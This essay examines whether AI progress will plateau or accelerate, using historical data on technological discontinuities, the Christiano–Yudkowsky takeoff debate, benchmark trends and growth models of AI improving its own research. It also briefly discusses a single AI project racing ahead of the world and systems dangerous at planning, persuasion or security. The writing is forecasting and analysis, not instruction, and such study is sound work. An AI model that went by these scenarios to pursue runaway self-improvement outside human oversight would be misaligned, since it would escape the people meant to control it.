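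Data may also run short. Developers need more and better data as their systems grow, and human writing is a poor source of examples of reasoning beyond human ability. They can work around this shortage in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and a system can learn from its own attempts. This is harder to do for choosing good research questions, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was right.

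AI's weakest results are in work of that kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay from November 2026, argues that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. According to the essay, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

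I think the best version of the ceiling claim is that AI's usefulness could level off, even as its scores on tidy tests keep rising, if developers can't make it reliable at messy work. But OpenAI's own figures show quick improvement on real research tasks. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Their performance was still very uneven. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of the time at launching them.

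The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on messy work from outside the AI companies. It gives them real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. It still failed on most projects, but such a rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already levelled off at practical work. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the index will have to flatten eventually, and that won't be evidence of a ceiling on AI.

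METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The investigation covered one company over 11 weeks, so it is better evidence about the next year than about the next decade.

### A high plateau

The argument from bridges is meant to reassure people, but it can do so only if AI levels off at a low enough level of ability. Airliners levelled off at around 900 kilometres an hour, about nine times as fast as a cheetah. If AI followed the same pattern and levelled off similarly far above human ability, the danger from systems that were better than people at planning, persuasion or computer security would remain even after they stopped improving. Their owners could also keep running more copies of them, as airlines kept buying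 planes long after planes had stopped getting faster.

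## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

The pace claim offers the reassurance that even if AI ends up far above human ability, it might get there slowly enough for people to adapt. To test this, we need to know how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trends. The research group AI Impacts has done the most thorough search for such cases. Big jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, and most of them have identifiable causes.

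### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) describes a method for measuring these jumps. The researchers started with an invention that someone suspected of causing a jump. They chose a measure that the invention might have affected, collected historical data on it, and fitted a trend to the data before each new point. To get the size of the discontinuity, they calculated how many years the latest gain would have taken on that trend and subtracted the years it actually took. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then gained 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

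AI Impacts treats a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above that as large. The researchers also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation. This removes some of the most spectacular numbers. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead among the tallest structures standing at the time, and it didn't make the list of large, robust jumps. Ten events did:

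| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
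| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

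*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in the summary, while the group's main page gives 38 throughout. Twelve of the trends contained a large, robust jump, which is 32 per cent of either total. Besides the ten events in the table, 53 others caused smaller or less clear jumps. Together, these 63 events produced 88 jumps, because one event can affect several measures. The ten events in the table account for 14 of the 88. Djoser counts three times because it jumped ahead of the trend on three measures of height, the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight count twice each, and the other seven count once each.

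### A rate of what?

Those figures yield several base rates for large, robust jumps, and they differ enormously:

| Base rate | Value |
|---|---|
| Areas of technology with at least one jump | 9 of 21, or 43% |
| Trends with at least one jump | 12 of 38, or 32% |
| Share of new data points that were jumps | 1.4% |
| Jumps per trend per year, averaged across trends | 0.1% |
| Jumps per year, pooling the years of every trend | 0.02% |

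The last two rows differ in how much weight they give long trends. Suppose one trend covers 100 years and has one jump, while another covers 9,900 years and has none. Averaging their yearly rates of 1 per cent and zero gives 0.5 per cent, while pooling the years gives one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01 per cent. Some of AI Impacts' trends include thousands of years with hardly any data, which lowers the pooled rate.

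The 32 per cent figure is a poor guide to whether AI will jump in the next ten years, because many of the trends ran for centuries. At 0.1 per cent a year, a single measure has about a 1 per cent chance of jumping within a decade. But people measure AI in dozens of ways. If 50 measures were independent, the chance of at least one jumping in ten years would be 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent. Measures of AI tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower. Still, someone who picks the measure afterwards is much more likely to find a jump than someone who names it in advance.

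All these rates are probably too high for technology in general. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats the results as a loose upper limit.

A different problem is that counting in years makes jumps in AI harder to find. The length of task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would have to multiply it by ten billion. Suppose a new system raised that length overnight from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. Employers would find that very sudden, but an increase of about 170 times is only 2.2 years of progress at that rate, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it even as a moderate discontinuity. The pace claim could therefore hold by this standard even if the world had no time to adapt.

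### Why the ten jumps happened

Some jumps occurred when steady progress crossed a threshold. Planes got faster for years after 1903, but none could compete with ships across the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed close to the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

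Missiles had an even sharper threshold. An intercontinental missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The first one to succeed was therefore certain to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone could have predicted this jump by watching rockets improve, though not from the record of Atlantic crossing speeds.

Heavy spending and unusual aims explain other jumps. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, though it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. The German army built the Paris Gun to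 frighten Parisians, and accepted a small shell and poor accuracy so that it could fire the shell 25 miles into the air. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one.

Defenders of the pace claim will find the superconductor harder to dismiss. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 a new kind of material reached that limit, and a year later a related one passed 90 kelvin. Nuclear weapons also relied on a recent discovery in basic physics, as well as on heavy spending. In both cases the old trend was a poor guide because the new technology worked in a different way.

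Whether a technology jumps ahead of its trend also depends on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons jumped ahead in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in destruction per dollar.

Even once the measure is settled, the size of a jump depends on the shape chosen for the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. If the earlier progress was exponential, power doubled twice in a thousand years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, which puts the bomb some 5,600 years ahead of the trend, not far from AI Impacts' estimate. If we fit a straight line instead, the bomb was three million years ahead. For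 the *Great Eastern*, the usual methods give a jump of about 400 years. But the growth in warships' size had been accelerating, and a curve that allows for this cuts the jump to 11 or 13 years.

Jumps were also much more common in measures of a product's secondary features than in measures of its main purpose. Sixteen trends tracked a feature that is useful but isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less robust ones. Six trends tracked roughly what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, and averaged 0.3 jumps each, none of them large. I think this is the survey's best support for the pace claim, because people who pay for AI want overall performance and developers work hard to provide it. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten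 years or more.

Two AI trends are a small sample, though. AI Impacts also found that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those the change came at the same time as a jump. Superconducting temperatures, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace describes this link between jumps and changes in the rate of progress as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress to follow, not a return to the old trend.

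### A list that nobody chose for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, ranging from aviation and aluminium to candles and roller coasters. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the actual or possible jumps as big, which gives a base rate for big jumps of 24 per cent across the 50 technologies.

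Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust one. That would be 4 in 50, which he rounded up to 10 per cent. To get a yearly rate, he averaged the time each technology had taken to make its first big jump. The result was 1,055 years, or about 0.1 per cent a year, but this includes the thousands of years in which people knew about aluminium or dreamed of flying. When he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average fell to 88 years, or roughly 1 per cent a year.

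The yearly rate of 1 per cent applies to a technology that we already know will jump. For a technology picked at random, Sempere multiplied that rate by his 10 per cent chance of a large jump, which again gives 0.1 per cent a year. For AI, he raised the chance of a large jump to about 30 per cent, and the yearly rate if one is coming to perhaps 2 per cent. He admitted that he had no principled method for this adjustment, and noted that the numbers might apply only while people are doing the research.

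A researcher from AI Impacts pointed out that Sempere's list has its own selection problem. Some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, and a broad field may well include a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere then separated the broad entries from the narrow ones and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each group. This is some evidence against the objection, although he made all the judgements himself.

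In online discussions in 2021, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested starting from a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would make a dramatic leap when it reached roughly human ability. Sempere objected that the base rate from his list was much higher. Shah accepted 24 per cent as reasonable for a big jump at *some* point in a technology's history, but his own estimate was for a jump at one particular point. If a jump is equally likely at any time, and the period around human ability makes up a fifth of AI's history, the chance of a jump in that period is about 5 per cent.

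Shah gave further reasons for a lower estimate. People had worked on AI for 60 years and had probably found most of the easy gains. Nobody could point to anything that ought to cause a jump, whereas physicists could before the atomic bomb. The leap people feared from AI was also far bigger than most of those on the list. He questioned some of Sempere's entries too. For petroleum, the jump was in how much people used, which happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one. The type of transistor Sempere counted as a possible big jump was at first slower and less reliable than its rival.

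These are good objections to Sempere's number, but they don't show that Shah's is right. Five per cent was a rough starting point, and most of his adjustments depend on a view of how AI works. His point about past effort is the most persuasive, because it agrees with AI Impacts' finding that jumps are rare on the measures people care about most.

Commenters on Sempere's post also discussed whether a sudden increase in spending could make AI jump ahead of its trend. One imagined a secret Manhattan Project for AI that was about to finish. It might cost $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing power was then growing, a ten-thousandfold increase would put the secret project slightly less than four years ahead. That wouldn't count as a discontinuity either, though rival governments would surely notice the lead.

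### A thousand years of progress in matrix multiplication

AI itself produced one of the largest recent jumps on any measure. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers running AI spend much of their time multiplying matrices. For two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the number of arithmetic operations grows roughly as *n* raised to some power, and mathematicians have tried for decades to lower that exponent. The textbook method has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in 1969, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.3755 in 1990. By 2024 it had fallen only to about 2.3713. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI showed in October 2026 that algorithms can bring the exponent as close to 2.25 as anyone likes.

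AI Impacts' method gives the size of the jump:

1. From 1990 to 2024 the exponent fell by 0.0042 in 34 years, or about 0.00012 a year.
2. The new result lowered it by another 0.1213.
3. At the earlier rate, that would have taken about 980 years.

Sources disagree slightly about the record that OpenAI beat. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) puts it at 2.371055. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives 2.371177 as the result of OpenAI's October paper, but since that paper reached 2.25, this is more likely to be the earlier record. The calculation gives between 930 and 980 years with any of these figures. The starting date makes a far bigger difference:

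| Earlier trend | Fall in the exponent per year | Years of progress in the 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1990 | 0.021 | 6 |
| 1969–2024 | 0.0080 | 15 |
| 1990–2024 | 0.00012 | about 980 |

AI Impacts can split a trend into separate periods where progress has clearly slowed down or sped up, so it would probably use the last row. That seems right to me, since nobody in 2024 had reason to expect a return to the pace of the 1970s. But someone who wanted to deny any jump could use the first row, and the arithmetic would be just as correct.

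The exponent also isn't what most people care about. For grids with 10,000 rows, lowering it from 2.3713 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations to about a third, if nothing else changed. In practice such methods have a large fixed overhead, and the result won't make computers any faster. A more practical measure is the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4-by-4 grids. Strassen's method takes 49, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48.

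In November OpenAI published a proof that no exact method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 2.25. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*, the company also released a version of the proof, limited to calculations without division, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. After 34 years of almost no movement, the exponent fell to this limit, a drop that would have taken about a thousand years at the earlier pace. Like the wheeled suitcase, this case contradicts the pace claim and fits the ceiling claim.

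This was a jump in mathematics made by AI, not a jump in AI's own ability. A system only slightly better than its predecessor might be the first able to find a particular proof, just as the plane of 1919 was only slightly better than other planes of its time. OpenAI may also have put more effort into the problem than anyone else had. We can't tell how often such jumps happen from one example chosen for its size, but it does show how steady progress in AI could lead to sudden changes in the fields where people use it.

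### Crowded fields and worse versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the pace claim at length in 2021. Christiano's case for gradual progress goes roughly like this:

1. If something would be very valuable, many people will try to build it.
2. A slightly worse version is usually easier to build and almost as useful.
3. So somebody will build the worse version first, and the better one will be a modest improvement on it.

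So a crowded, well-funded field has few large gains left for one team to find. Christiano thinks jumps mostly happen in small fields. Hardly anyone was working on powered flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, and their first plane had little practical use. Programmers had worked on computer Go alone or in small groups for years, and it improved suddenly when DeepMind took it on with a large team and a large budget. Christiano expected progress in AI to become smoother as the field grew.

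AI Impacts quotes an earlier definition from Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is much faster than the slow takeoff that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*, which lasts decades or centuries.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a calculation that shows how steep Christiano's version could be. Suppose that AI can do whatever people do, so that the economy's output is simply human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year:

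| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. The economy then doubles again in year 5, so this narrowly counts as a slow takeoff. Two years before the economy reaches twice its original size, AI adds barely a tenth to what people produce. If AI output more than tripled each year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

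Yudkowsky rejected the inference that nearly the same technology will have nearly the same effect. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they haven't travelled a tenth of the way to the moon. No earlier cryptocurrency both used most of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth of its transactions. He expected that after any sudden event, people could look back and find something that had been growing smoothly all along.

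A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar complaint about the whole search for discontinuities, arguing that with enough archives and hindsight, even the industrial revolution can look continuous. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. European shipbuilders improved their vessels over centuries, but the Aztecs had not been following that progress and met the results all at once. Whether a change counts as sudden therefore depends partly on whether the observer has been watching the right measure.

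Christiano answered the argument from chimpanzees by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so there was no pressure for chimpanzees to become somewhat good at it. AI developers, he argued, are trying to make useful systems, and will build and sell the intermediate ones. This is a fair reply, and the large market for imperfect AI since then supports it. But his reply assumes that useful intermediate systems are possible at every stage, which is part of what Yudkowsky denied.

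Another objection is that Christiano's rule depends on where someone draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but plenty were working on flight if we count balloons and airships. If a small group made a breakthrough in AI with some new method, a defender of the rule could say afterwards that the relevant field was that method, which few people had been working on. The rule is testable only if its defenders name the field beforehand.

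Carl Shulman, another researcher in the 2021 discussions, sided with Christiano. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said that AI Impacts' data had strengthened his view that big jumps are rare. He considered nuclear weapons an extreme case even within that data, and noted that they came from the country with the most money to spend. By his account, the largest gains in military power per dollar came over the following decade, with the hydrogen bomb. He had also bet that DeepMind's AlphaGo program would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, based partly on the trend in Go programs and DeepMind's increased spending. AlphaGo's win surprised many people, but it was partly predictable from that trend and spending.

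Yudkowsky asked what would convince Shulman that he was wrong. Shulman named a sharp break in the error curves for programming or for problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. The break would have to come from a single discovery much bigger than the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, not from a larger budget. Yudkowsky agreed that such a break was much more likely on his view than on Christiano's. But he didn't predict one within three years, and he thought one would become more likely as AI got closer to being able to end the world. Gradual progress before then is therefore weak evidence against his view.

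The two sides also disagree less about danger than it might seem. Shulman thought AI would produce a great deal of economic value before it matched people, and that once it matched them, an intelligence explosion would follow in less than a year. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent. Neither was defending the argument from bridges. They thought AI's progress would be gradual enough to measure and predict, but they didn't think it would be slow.

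### A test that turns steady gains into a jump

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of small interactive puzzles, show how hard it can be to tell a leap from steady improvement. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle environments, and leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Steady improvement in AI would produce much the same result on a test that runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

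Suppose that a model's odds of solving a typical puzzle start at 1 to 99 in March and double every month:

| Month | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| May | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| July | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| September | 64 to 99 | 39% |
| November | 256 to 99 | 72% |

The score rises by 3 points in the first two months and by 33 in the last two, although the odds double every month. Extending a straight line through the March and May scores gives about 13 per cent for November. By AI Impacts' method, the rise from May to November amounts to nearly four years of progress in six months.

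The real scores between March and November may have followed a different path, so the two published results can't show that the gains were steady. They can't show a leap either, because improvement barely changes the score when a model is still too weak to solve the puzzles or can already solve nearly all of them. The score also depends on the test setup, since the same model scored almost 30 points higher, at 100 per cent, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

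Many practical uses of AI have a similar threshold. If a business can use a system only when it succeeds more than half the time, a model following the table would go from useless in September to good enough in October. Christiano could point out that the odds had doubled on schedule every month, while Yudkowsky could cite the business's change in how it worked within a few weeks.

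## AI that helps to build better AI

The reason people most often give for making an exception of AI is that a better AI system may help to design its successor, which a better bridge can't do. This is an argument about mechanism, so it doesn't depend on AI resembling some past case:

1. How fast a technology improves depends on how much research goes into it and how hard the next improvement is to find.
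2. A better bridge adds almost nothing to the research that goes into bridges.
3. A better AI system can add a great deal to the research that goes into AI.
4. So AI may speed up in conditions where bridges would slow down.

The conclusion is hedged with "may" because the third step gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress will slow anyway.

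### Trends that depend on the engineers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes the dispute as a conflict between the outside view and the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning about relying on past trends. Lucas wrote it in 1976, when the United States had both high unemployment and high inflation. Economists had previously seen a trade-off between the two, known as the Phillips curve, while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect higher inflation, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that a new policy may change the behaviour behind a past trend, so to predict the policy's effect, economists need a model of things it leaves alone, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

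Yudkowsky applies this to computer chips. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of computing power followed the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested, on the spot, that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. In his view, Moore's Law reflects how fast human engineers solved increasingly hard problems, and faster engineers would solve them sooner. If the engineers ran on the computers they were improving, and the first doubling took 18 months, the next would take 9, the one after that 4.5, and so on, until computing speed became infinite after 36 months.

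He doesn't believe that number, but he thinks the direction is right. Minds running a million times as fast as ours could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next chip, although their factories might slow them down.

The same warning applies to the growth in record bridge spans, which depended on human engineers and their clients as well as on steel.

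Hanson was not persuaded, and again wanted new concepts to prove useful in familiar cases first. Nobody can measure the "difficulty" of the next chip the way they can count transistors. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust the old trend once AI does the research, but we can't use it to predict the new trend.

### When each doubling comes sooner

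Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a model that several researchers have adapted from the economics of growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power. The amount of AI research labour is then *C* × *A*, and

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × (*C* × *A*)^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*) = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

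Here *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is the return on more research effort, and it is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3. When *A* doubles, AI does twice as much research, which makes progress 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. But the remaining ideas are 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as hard to find. Together, these effects make progress 1.23 times as fast, so each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. Relative to the first doubling, the times form the series 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, which adds up to about 5.3. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take about 32 months in total.

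Now suppose that *β* is 0.9. Then *λ* − *β* is −0.3, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

| *λ* − *β* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 months | 2.6 months | 0.9 months | 2.3 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.3 | 6 months | 14 months | 39 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The feedback claim is true in the last row, but AI still reaches that efficiency in 15 years.

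For bridges, the research labour doesn't depend on *A*. With a fixed number of engineers and a *β* of 0.3, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, whereas AI with the same *β* speeds up. Someone can therefore accept that ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both fields and still expect progress to speed up in AI while it slows down in bridge engineering. Whether AI progress speeds up depends on whether *λ* is larger than *β*.

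In the model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, because *A* measures efficiency. Ord suggests treating the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Fixed computing power

The table assumes that computing power, *C*, stays constant. In this model, a constant *C* isn't enough to prevent an explosion. A larger *C* would make every doubling quicker, but whether the doublings get shorter or longer depends on *λ* − *β*, which *C* doesn't affect.

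This result is doubtful because the model treats research as pure thinking. AI researchers also have to train systems and run experiments, which use computing power too. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that the exponent for thinking alone, *λ*, is halved from 0.6 to 0.3. If *β* is also 0.3, the difference between *λ* and *β* is zero and every doubling takes six months. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, extra thinking eventually adds nothing, and progress slows as it does for bridges.

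Better AI could loosen this limit by designing more informative experiments or learning the same thing from smaller ones. Computing power also grows in practice. But a new chip factory or power station takes years to build, so an intelligence explosion that took only months would have to rely mostly on existing computers.

### The time around the loop

Fermi's reactor shows how much delays can slow growth. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came late, released as fragments of split atoms broke down further. Yudkowsky notes that without these late neutrons *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. Because growth depended on them, the reaction rate took two minutes to double. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k* of 1.0006, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times as fast.

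Ord calls the corresponding delay in AI the generation time, the time it takes for one improvement to contribute to the next. The equation above assumes that this happens instantly, but an AI company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help to build its successor. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large each improvement is.

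In a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, AIs do the research that makes computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AIs running on them need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If instead no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 45 months in total, and computers then get 16 times faster every year. After five and a quarter years, they are about a thousand times as fast as at the start.

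Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. He describes a possible course in which progress speeds up as AI takes over from people, settles at a much faster but steady rate of growth, and finally levels off. He finds an intelligence explosion credible but thinks self-improvement probably won't cause one. AI has so far been most useful for programming and simple experiments, while research also requires choosing good questions and inventing new approaches. Even if an AI could do all of this, progress might still level off.

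His doubts are less reassuring than they seem. The feedback claim is almost certainly true if "running away" means growing towards infinity, but progress could still be very fast. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. The feedback claim supports the argument from bridges only if it also rules out speed-ups that people can't keep up with.

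### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it is an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate, and that the claim needs extraordinary evidence. He cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the human population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off, at around 11 billion by 2100 in the projection he cites.

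Much of Thorstad's case rests on falling research productivity. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, Moore's Law continued only because companies put vastly more labour and money into chip research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research will face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, regardless of who works on it.

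He is right about that, but the chip figures also support the other side. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. The effort needed rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, so it doubled roughly once for every five doublings of the chips. If the researchers had run on those chips, their capacity for research would have doubled each time the chips did, far more often than the work required. In the model's terms, *β* was about a fifth of *λ*, well inside the range for an explosion.

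This calculation leaves out the factories, which became enormously expensive and couldn't have been built by extra thinking alone. AI software may also be a harder subject than chips. A field like drug research, where each success now costs at least forty times what it once did, would be far harder to speed up in this way. So evidence that ideas are getting harder to find establishes the feedback claim only if it also shows that they are getting harder fast enough.

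Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If the same is true of AI research, each round of self-improvement will add less than the last. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle". His main evidence against it is human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified".

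The shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it does with METR's time horizons. Ord explains that a chess rating is logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially. Neither scale measures how much a better AI system would help with AI research.

### What a system can learn from

Another objection is that intelligence doesn't grow by itself, because it depends on the surroundings a mind learns from. According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On that definition, what a system can do depends on both its intelligence and what it has had the chance to learn. A system that improves itself inside a data centre might run out of things to learn from.

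Ord's list of possible ceilings includes several of this kind. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, and it might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Training data also leaves out a lot of what people know but can't easily put into words. Unlimited computing power might not be enough where nobody has a clear way to score answers.

AI research, though, suffers less from this problem than most kinds of work, because a computer can measure a system's prediction error or check whether new software trains a system with less computation. The objection therefore does little to rule out a runaway in the efficiency of AI software. It works better against the assumption that such a runaway would produce a system good at everything, since AI might become superb at designing AI and still lack the knowledge to run a hospital.

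### One project against the world

Hanson's objection concerns where an explosion could happen. Yudkowsky gives a version that he attributes roughly to Hanson, although Hanson hadn't confirmed it. In this version, no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of all progress in computer science, and this won't change when AI reaches human ability. AI will therefore improve along with the world economy, and no single project will race ahead.

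Hanson modelled an economy in which people copy human minds into software, so that anyone who buys more computers gets more skilled workers. Yudkowsky objected that the model leaves out minds that are faster, larger or better designed. He thought these would matter much more than extra copies, since no number of chimpanzees could replace one human researcher. Hanson replied that he didn't consider these factors negligible, but that every model has to leave out some important ones.

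A speed-up could increase a leader's advantage even without runaway improvement. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and doubles its pace, its six-month lead then equals a year of progress at the old rate. But rivals can use AI in their own research too, and if they all speed up together, the order may not change.

Hanson disputes that one project will leave the rest behind, but he expects the whole world economy to speed up enormously, so the future he describes does not resemble the history of bridges.

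### Tools that made better tools

Computers have helped engineers to design better computers for decades. By 2013, the largest chips in one common family had over two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky notes that people could no longer design them without computers. Each generation of chips therefore helped to produce the next, but progress didn't explode. This history is better evidence for the feedback claim than anything about bridges, because computers contributed to their own improvement.

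The usual reply is that computers took over only part of the work. If AI makes a share *p* of the research *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI makes it 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI makes it instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
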